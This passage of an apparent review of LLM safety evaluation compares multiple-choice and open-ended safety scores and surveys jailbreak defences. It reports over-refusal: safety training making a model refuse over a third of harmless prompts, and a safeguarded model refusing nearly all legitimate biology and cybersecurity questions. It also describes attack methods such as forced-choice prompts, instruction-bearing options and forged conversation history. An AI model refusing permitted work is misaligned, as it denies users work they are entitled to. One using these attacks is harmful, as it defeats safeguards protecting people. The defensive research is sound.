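| BBQ | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| Resistance to sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

The open-ended format gave higher scores on all three safety tests but a lower score on general knowledge, so it doesn't make every test easier.

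The gap on sycophancy varied widely between models:

| Model | Multiple choice | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 57.1% | 60.0% |
| Opus 4.6 | 42.1% | 75.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 32.1% | 48.6% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 22.1% | 53.6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 15.0% | 29.3% |

GPT-5.2's results differed between formats by only four responses out of 140, while Opus 4.6's score rose by almost 33 points and passed GPT-5.2's. An evaluator choosing the less sycophantic of the two would pick a different model in each format.

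Software extracted the multiple-choice answers, but a model judged the open ones, so part of each gap could also come from the judge. Gringras therefore attributes the gaps to the whole procedure rather than to a change in the models' underlying safety. None of the four tests in the comparison measures hazardous knowledge or refusal of harmful requests.

### Choosing a safe answer and declining a request

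To pass a multiple-choice safety question, a model has to cooperate with the person asking by comparing the options and selecting the acceptable one. Declining a harmful request is a different skill, because the model has to recognize a problem with the task itself and refuse to cooperate.

Refusing harmful requests and recognizing harm are separate skills, and a model can have one without the other. A model that refused everything would get a perfect score on the open-ended questions in *Fake Alignment* and zero on the multiple-choice ones, where it has to choose the safe option. In the SDGO tests, by contrast, Qwen2.5-72B recognized disguised requests as harmful but failed to resist most of them.

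Training a model to give safe open-ended answers may not improve its multiple-choice answers. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned two models to give the safe answers from their test as open-ended responses. Both models then scored 100% on the open questions, but on multiple choice one gained only 12 points and the other lost 4. The researchers conclude that the models had memorized how a safe answer sounds without understanding what makes it safe. The models may instead have understood the answers but had no practice choosing between them, especially under such strict scoring.

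*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) removed weights that models use to generate harmful content, then tested whether the models could still refuse, detect harm and explain it. It concludes that generating harmful content relies on a different mechanism from those three abilities. This supports testing what a model produces separately from what it recognizes, but doesn't show that detection and refusal are separate from each other.

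WMDP measures hazardous knowledge, not whether a model chooses a safe option or declines. A correct answer means the model probably knows a hazardous fact, and a wrong answer counts as the safer result.

### Questions with no right answer

A model might pick a letter whatever the options are because it follows instructions too readily, whether or not the question involves harm. Góral, Wiśnios and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Wait, that's not an option*, using two-option questions in which both options were wrong. A model passed if it said so or gave the correct answer.

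GPT-4o got every sum right when one of the two options was correct, but it never objected when both were wrong and the prompt didn't warn that the correct answer might be missing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet objected 99% of the time with that warning and almost never without it. On the simple sums, several models objected more often when the researchers dropped the instruction to answer only with a letter, or had the model reason first. That fits the idea that answering immediately keeps a model from checking the options, but again doesn't show which internal process is responsible.

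Training a model to be helpful can make it accept bad options, but doesn't always. Qwen2-Math-7B objected to them 99% of the time before instruction and preference training and 16% afterwards. For DeepSeekMath-7B, the rate fell from 92% to 12% after instruction tuning, then rose to 100% after preference training.

These questions were mostly harmless, so objecting to them isn't the same as refusing to give harmful help. A smaller test came closer to measuring that kind of refusal, using 50 questions whose options were all unsafe or plainly wrong. GPT-4o rejected both options in 88% of these when the prompt gave no hint and in 68% when the prompt required a choice. Llama 3.1 405B's rates were 96% and 82%.

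GPT-4o was far more willing to reject unsafe or absurd options than wrong sums, even when the prompt required a letter. But in the example Góral and colleagues give, the user asks for safe cleaning advice and is offered two dangerous answers. This result doesn't contradict the near-zero refusal on WMDP, because rejecting dangerous cleaning advice helps the user, while refusing a WMDP question withholds what the user asked for.

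### Options that contain instructions

Liou, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *OI-Bench*, tested whether text inside an option can act as an instruction. They added a fifth option to each of 3,000 ordinary questions on general knowledge, logic and common sense. This option didn't answer the question but told the model to choose it. They also report an "attack success rate", but it measures the share of correct answers that became wrong after the addition, not harmful help.

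Across 12 models, the share of correct answers that became wrong averaged 9% for options that appealed to authority, 13% for offers of rewards, 14% for a mixed group that included direct commands, and 20% for threats. High accuracy on the original questions didn't guarantee resistance, since Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the most accurate models but threats made 39% of its correct answers wrong. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the share was about 5% for every type of option.

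Some of these changes may be ordinary instability. Claude Haiku 4.5's overall accuracy rose by about seven points when Liou and colleagues added an option that appealed to authority, so many of its answers must have changed from wrong to right. Comparing these results with those from a fifth option with no instruction would show how many of the changes came from the instruction itself. In *Obedience or Vigilance?*, a short study with the same design, Liou, Tang and Yen (2026) found models most vulnerable to contradictory options, so the ranking of option types probably depends on which types a study includes.

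OI-Bench shows that models do more with a list of options than compare them. Its questions were harmless, so it doesn't show whether an added option would make a model comply with a harmful request.

### What can an evaluator learn from the score?

A high WMDP score is reasonable evidence that a model has hazardous knowledge. Suppressing refusal is useful here because refusals would hide that knowledge. Still, some correct answers may come from clues in the options. *BenchMarker* (2026) checks for multiple-choice items that models can answer from the options alone.

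A high score doesn't show that the model would help someone cause harm. Li and colleagues point out that the model might be unable to combine separate facts into the steps needed to build a weapon. It might also refuse when asked in ordinary language, as Llama often did on some questions.

They take a low score to mean that the model probably lacks the knowledge, but recognize that it could have the knowledge without revealing it in its answers. Unlearning cut one model's accuracy on the biology questions from 65.5% to 29.3%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. They then trained a probe to recover the answers from the model's activations. The probe did only slightly better than chance, which makes hidden knowledge less likely in that case.

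To find out whether a model refuses, an evaluator has to ask open-ended questions and read the whole response. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* recommends reporting open-ended results beside multiple-choice scores. Some of WMDP's biology questions make sense only as multiple choice, so removing the options doesn't always produce a fair open-ended question. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) therefore used a model to sort the questions by whether they could be answered without their options.

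Even a well-matched test can miss a change of format in use. In one system Gringras tested, software split each task into parts and usually dropped the answer options from the parts it sent to the model. Safety scores fell by 7.3 points on average. Restoring the options on 200 bias and truthfulness questions recovered between 40% and 91% of the loss for four models, but none for Llama 4 Maverick.

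## Which defences restore refusal, and what do they cost?

Several defences restore refusal under the conditions researchers have tested. Giving models an explicit way to decline has almost no downside, and it cut the attack success rate (ASR) on forced-choice questions to 6.7% or less on five of six models. Safety training can also work, but two methods left a reasoning model refusing more than a third of harmless test prompts. Researchers have much less evidence on how to restore refusal when an explicit request appears within long benign text.

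### An explicit way to decline

If models answer forced-choice questions because refusing would leave the task unfinished, listing an option to decline should restore refusal. Chen and colleagues, who ran the forced-choice experiment, added a refusal option to their English questions. They used the format that asks for a choice and an explanation:

| Model | ASR without refusal option | ASR with refusal option |
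|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 34.3% | 1.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.7% | 0.3% |
| GPT-5 | 4.3% | 0.7% |
| Qwen3-Max | 66.0% | 1.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 96.7% | 6.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.0% | 64.7% |

The results for the first five models fit the task-completion explanation, and they usually selected the new option. Llama-3.1-8B selected it only 2.0% of the time and refused in its own words 33.3% of the time. Without the option, Llama-3.1-8B had already avoided giving harmful help on 30.0% of the questions, so adding it made little or no difference.

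A refusal option may also work as a reminder, because it puts the idea of refusing into the prompt. In another test, Chen and colleagues left the forced-choice question unchanged and added a safety preamble to the system prompt, the developer's instructions that a model reads before the user's message. GPT-4o's ASR again fell from 34.3% to 1.3%. This suggests that a reminder can be enough to make GPT-4o refuse, even when the question lists no way to decline. They tested the preamble only on GPT-4o, so it's unclear whether it would help Llama-3.1-8B.

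Both defences add only a little text and need no training. But Chen and colleagues tested them only on harmful questions, so their results don't show whether the defences also make models decline harmless ones. A refusal option helps only when the developer controls the list of answers, since a user seeking harmful help would leave it out. It suits forms and decision tools. Chen and colleagues suggest developers of these tools could also let the model pass a case to a person.

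### Training on refusals in the same format

Chen and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, the model that the refusal option had barely helped. They first trained it only on refusals of harmful multiple-choice questions, and it began to refuse harmless ones too. It had apparently learned to refuse based on the format itself.

The next version's training data combined 210 harmful questions and refusals with 210 harmless questions in the same format. On 60 harmful and 60 harmless questions held out from training, ASR fell from 65.0% to 0.0%, and the model refused none of the harmless questions. Its accuracy on the harmless questions rose from 86.7% to 93.3%, but this is a gain of only four questions and could be chance.

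This supports the idea that ordinary safety training fails here because it doesn't cover the format. But the pilot was small, and with no failures in 60 questions, the true failure rate could still be about 5%. The harmful test questions also used the same format as the training examples. Testing the model on other formats, or on the harder questions that other models wrote, would show whether it had learned to recognize harm or only a narrow pattern.

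### Sharpening attention

Hu and colleagues designed a defence around their finding that jailbreaks draw attention away from the harmful request. Their method, attention sharpening, divides the attention scores for the user's prompt by a temperature *T* below 1 before the softmax step. This gives more weight to the tokens that already score highest. In the earlier toy calculation, the request's share of the attention becomes

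share = *m*·e^(*s*/*T*) / (*m*·e^(*s*/*T*) + *n*)

A 20-token request among 10,000 benign tokens, with a score advantage *s* of 2, has a 1.5% share without sharpening, 23% at *T* = 0.4 and 98% at *T* = 0.2. But if the benign tokens score higher than the request, *s* is negative and sharpening reduces the request's share further.

Hu and colleagues tested the defence on the same four chat models as before, using jailbreaks that had succeeded without any defence. They compared it with two earlier defences that alter the prompt, Token Highlighter and SmoothLLM. To measure answer quality, they recorded how often GPT-4 preferred a model's answers to those of an older model on 805 ordinary requests. The table gives averages over the four models:

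| Defence | ASR | Answer quality | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 83.2% | None |
| Attention sharpening | 51% | 80.7% | None |
| Token Highlighter | 48% | 82.9% | A gradient calculation and more memory |
| SmoothLLM | 29% | 66.1% | 20 times as many passes over the prompt |

With sharpening, ASR ranged from 28% on Gemma to 75% on Mistral. Lower temperatures reduced it further but also made ordinary answers worse. Hu and colleagues conclude that SmoothLLM harms answer quality too much to be practical. But they had meant to compare the defences at similar ASRs, and SmoothLLM's was much lower, so a weaker SmoothLLM setting might have harmed quality less.

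About half of the jailbreaks still worked with sharpening. This could mean that attention explains only part of the failure, or that sharpening often strengthened attention to the wrong text. Hu and colleagues also found that stronger settings of Token Highlighter and SmoothLLM restored attention to the request and lowered the attack success rate. They see this as support for their account, but these defences also damage the jailbreak text directly by altering the prompt, which could lower the success rate by itself.

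The test doesn't show whether sharpening helps against dilution by harmless text. Of the four attack methods, only many-shot jailbreaking relies on a long context, and its added text is harmful. The answer-quality score is also a poor measure of over-refusal, because it is based on ordinary requests rather than harmless requests about sensitive subjects.

### Safety training for reasoning models

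SafePATH and STAR-1 are safety-training methods for reasoning models. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* tested both with R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on its benchmark of stated and inferred harmful aims. Before this training, the model was safe on 72.0% of the stated aims and 34.2% of the inferred ones. Both methods raised safety on stated aims to 100%. SafePATH raised safety on inferred aims to 82.3%, and STAR-1 raised it to 55.0%.

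Both defences also greatly increased over-refusal. The original model refused 1.6% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, a standard test of over-refusal, compared with 41.2% with SafePATH and 36.4% with STAR-1. STAR-1 raised over-refusal by about 35 points, more than the 21 points it gained in safety on inferred aims. Much of the improvement may therefore come from refusing anything sensitive more often rather than from recognizing harm better.

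Defences don't always have such large drawbacks. In the same study, the instruction to consider combined harm, described earlier, improved GPT-oss-20b's safety far more than it raised over-refusal, though the models differed, so this isn't a direct comparison. More reasoning is another option, but it takes more computation. Moving from medium to high effort raised the average safety ratio from 64.6% to 80.4% but more than doubled the length of the reasoning.

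In *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025; a different group from the Zhang and colleagues who compared multi-turn attacks) suggest why safety and over-refusal often rise together. They trained probes on three models' activations to separate malicious prompts from ordinary ones, then applied them to 100 harmless prompts from a test set designed to provoke over-refusal. The probes tended to classify these prompts as malicious, so training a model to refuse malicious prompts could also make it refuse harmless ones that resemble them.

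The probes may have detected sensitive subjects instead of harm, because their harmless training examples were general requests. That would still fit the explanation, since a model that relied on the same cue would refuse harmless requests on those subjects. The researchers cite an extreme case in which one defence cut the attack success rate on Llama3-8B to 5.46% but made the model refuse 75.96% of harmless test prompts.

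To reduce over-refusal, they weight each malicious training example according to how closely it resembles the harmless prompts that models tend to refuse. They also train the model to refuse after harmful text has begun, when it has more context for its decision. They report a better balance between safety and over-refusal than existing methods achieve. The fine-tuning pilot by Chen and colleagues also needed harmless examples that resembled the harmful ones.

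### Detecting how someone frames a request

A detector can flag a suspicious prompt for other software to block, even if the model itself would comply. Farzam, Behabahani and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding in Plain Text*, built one for jailbreaks that keep a harmful goal but change its framing, meaning the way the user presents the request. Their method has three stages:

1. They assembled 6,269 prompts, many of which share a goal but differ in framing, or share a framing but differ in goal.
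2. They trained a small network to turn a language model's activations into one representation of the goal and another of the framing, without changing the model.
3. They recorded the framing of about 1,200 benign prompts. The detector flags a new prompt if its framing is more unusual than a threshold set at the 95th percentile.

The best-known earlier detector of this kind, JBShield, was 59% to 75% accurate across eight open models with 0.5 to 13 billion parameters. The new detector was 74% to 94% accurate when it used the layer that best separated harmful from benign framings.

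The main results include accuracy and F1, which falls with both missed attacks and false alarms, but not the false-alarm rate. The threshold is meant to flag about 5% of harmless prompts, but the real rate can be much higher. On Llama2-7B, a version that used only the last layer had an accuracy of 58% and an F1 of 0.70. If half of the test prompts were harmful, these scores imply that it flagged about 98% of the harmful prompts and 82% of the harmless ones.

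When attacks are rare, even a 5% false-alarm rate can mean that most alarms are false. Suppose 100 of every 100,000 prompts are jailbreaks, and a detector catches 90% of them while flagging 5% of harmless prompts. It would raise 90 correct alarms and 4,995 false ones.

Farzam and colleagues only partly separated goal from framing. In Llama-3-8B, a prompt's framing explained 22% of the variation in the framing representation and 18% of the variation in the goal representation. Because the detector flags unusual framing, it could work on new harmful goals, but it could also flag harmless requests with unusual framing.

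Their test doesn't cover long benign documents or forced-choice questions. Kramár and colleagues provide better evidence for long contexts, where their best Gemini probe rarely missed attacks or raised false alarms.

### Protecting the conversation history

Keeping the conversation history on the provider's server stops users from forging it, but other parts of the system can still change it. *Detectable Epistemic Attack Layers* (2026) lists several, including compromised software between the user and the model, databases that supply documents, and memory shared by several agents. It also notes that researchers have no standard way to compare defences against such changes.

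*Epistemic Policy Divergence in Multi-Turn LLM Contamination* (2026) demonstrates a check similar to the signature described earlier. After each turn, software stores a hash, a short code computed from the whole history. Before the next turn, the software checks the history against the hash and, if they don't match, replaces the history with the last clean copy.

The hash check detected all ten alterations to the history in one test. The researchers say this was expected, because the same software made the changes and checked for them. The check had no effect on attacks in the current prompt, because they leave the history intact. An attacker who can change both the history and the stored hash can defeat the check, so the hash needs a secret key and separate storage.

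The demonstration involved false claims, not harmful requests, so it doesn't measure refusal. If forged answers make a model comply, removing them should help restore refusal.

### Judging whole conversations

A detector that judges each message separately may miss a harmful aim that develops over several turns. It is also more likely to raise a false alarm as the number of messages grows. If each harmless message independently has a 10% chance of a false alarm, a harmless conversation with seven user messages has a 52% chance of at least one.

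*Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (2026) tested the same detector with and without the earlier user messages. A conversation counted as flagged if the detector raised an alarm at any turn. Given only the current message, the detector missed 6.34% of harmful conversations and flagged 51.22% of harmless ones. Given the earlier user messages as well, it missed 4.23% and flagged 21.95%.

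These percentages fit a test set of 142 harmful and 82 harmless conversations. If so, false alarms fell from 42 to 18 with the history, a clear improvement, and misses fell from nine to six, which could be chance. The detector still flagged more than one in five harmless conversations. A comparison classifier missed no harmful conversations because it flagged every conversation.

More context helped this detector, but the guard models tested earlier missed more harm as the text grew. The type of added text may explain the difference. Earlier messages can reveal what a user is trying to do, but the encyclopedia text around the unsafe passages in the guard-model tests was unrelated to the harm.

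The detector in *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (2026) summarizes each turn separately, then evaluates the sequence of summaries. It processes at most 256 tokens per turn and only the 24 most recent turns. These limits reduce computation, but the detector could miss a request buried in a long document or the opening message of a very long conversation.

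The table compares the main defences:

| Defence | Target | Effect | Cost or limit | Models tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal option | Forced choice | ASR from 34.3% to 1.3% on GPT-4o, but only from 70.0% to 64.7% on Llama-3.1-8B | Over-refusal unknown | Six, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 |
| Safety preamble | Forced choice | ASR from 34.3% to 1.3% | Over-refusal unknown | GPT-4o |
| Fine-tuning with harmless examples | Forced choice | ASR from 65.0% to 0.0% | Requires training; no refusals on 60 harmless questions | Llama-3.1-8B |
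| Attention sharpening | Loss of attention to the request | ASR from 100% to 51% | Answer quality down 2.4 points | Four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters |
| SafePATH | Unsafe reasoning | Safety on inferred aims from 34.2% to 82.3% | Over-refusal from 1.6% to 41.2% | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B |
| STAR-1 | Unsafe reasoning | Safety on inferred aims from 34.2% to 55.0% | Over-refusal from 1.6% to 36.4% | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B |
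| Framing detector | Concealed requests | Accuracy of 74% to 94% | False-alarm rate unclear | Eight open models |
| History check | Altered history | Detected all ten changes in one test | No effect on attacks in the current prompt | Demonstration with false claims |
| Conversation-level detector | Aims spread over several turns | Missed 4.23% of harmful conversations | False alarms on 21.95% of harmless ones | Separate detector on recorded conversations |

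The language models named in the table all date from 2025 or earlier, so these results may not apply to current ones.

### What developers report for recent models

Developers usually combine several defences, which makes it hard to tell how much each contributes. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI uses trained refusals, separate safety classifiers and later detection of misuse. On OpenAI's own cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI credits new training methods for the more reliable refusals. It also made its safeguards better at using context from other conversations.

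OpenAI reports in its safety overview of Astra that the model resists jailbreaks significantly better than GPT-5.6 Sol, including over longer sequences of messages and actions. This result is relevant to long contexts, but it doesn't separate the effect of length from the effects of history and repeated attempts.

Anthropic states in its 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 that the model performed about as well as Mythos 5 in multi-turn safety tests and rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics. It gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models.

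Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 behaves similarly to Opus 4.8 in multi-turn conversations and has one of the lowest over-refusal rates among recent models. Opus 5 produced fewer failed and borderline responses than Opus 4.8 in a new multi-turn test on election integrity.

Safety instructions in the system prompt on claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, improved how both models handled harmful requests. For Opus 5, they helped in both single-turn and multi-turn tests. The preamble that worked on GPT-4o takes the same general approach, so such instructions still seem useful on newer models, although these tests didn't use forced choice.

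In outside tests, Cisco found that somewhat older models were still more vulnerable to multi-turn attacks than to single-turn ones. The attack success rate rose from 2.19% to 11.16% for Claude Opus 4.5 and from 2.74% to 24.68% for GPT-5.4. Repeated attempts could explain these gaps, because at the single-turn rates, about five independent attempts would reach the multi-turn figure for Claude and about ten would for GPT-5.4.

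Cisco also found that turning on reasoning in Grok 4.1 Fast was associated with a 44.83-point drop in multi-turn attack success rate. Reasoning had the opposite effect on Qwen3 models in studies by Yan and colleagues and by Yang, so it isn't a dependable defence for every model.

The safeguards around a model can matter as much as its training. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two products use the same underlying model. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, so Anthropic offers it to everyone, while organizations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply to use Mythos.

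Such safeguards can block legitimate work. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes outside evaluations of the earlier Claude Fable 5. Vals AI, a testing company, reported that it refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, evaluators reported that it refused about 35%. The system flagged science questions as cybersecurity or biology and switched to Claude Opus 4.8 partway through.
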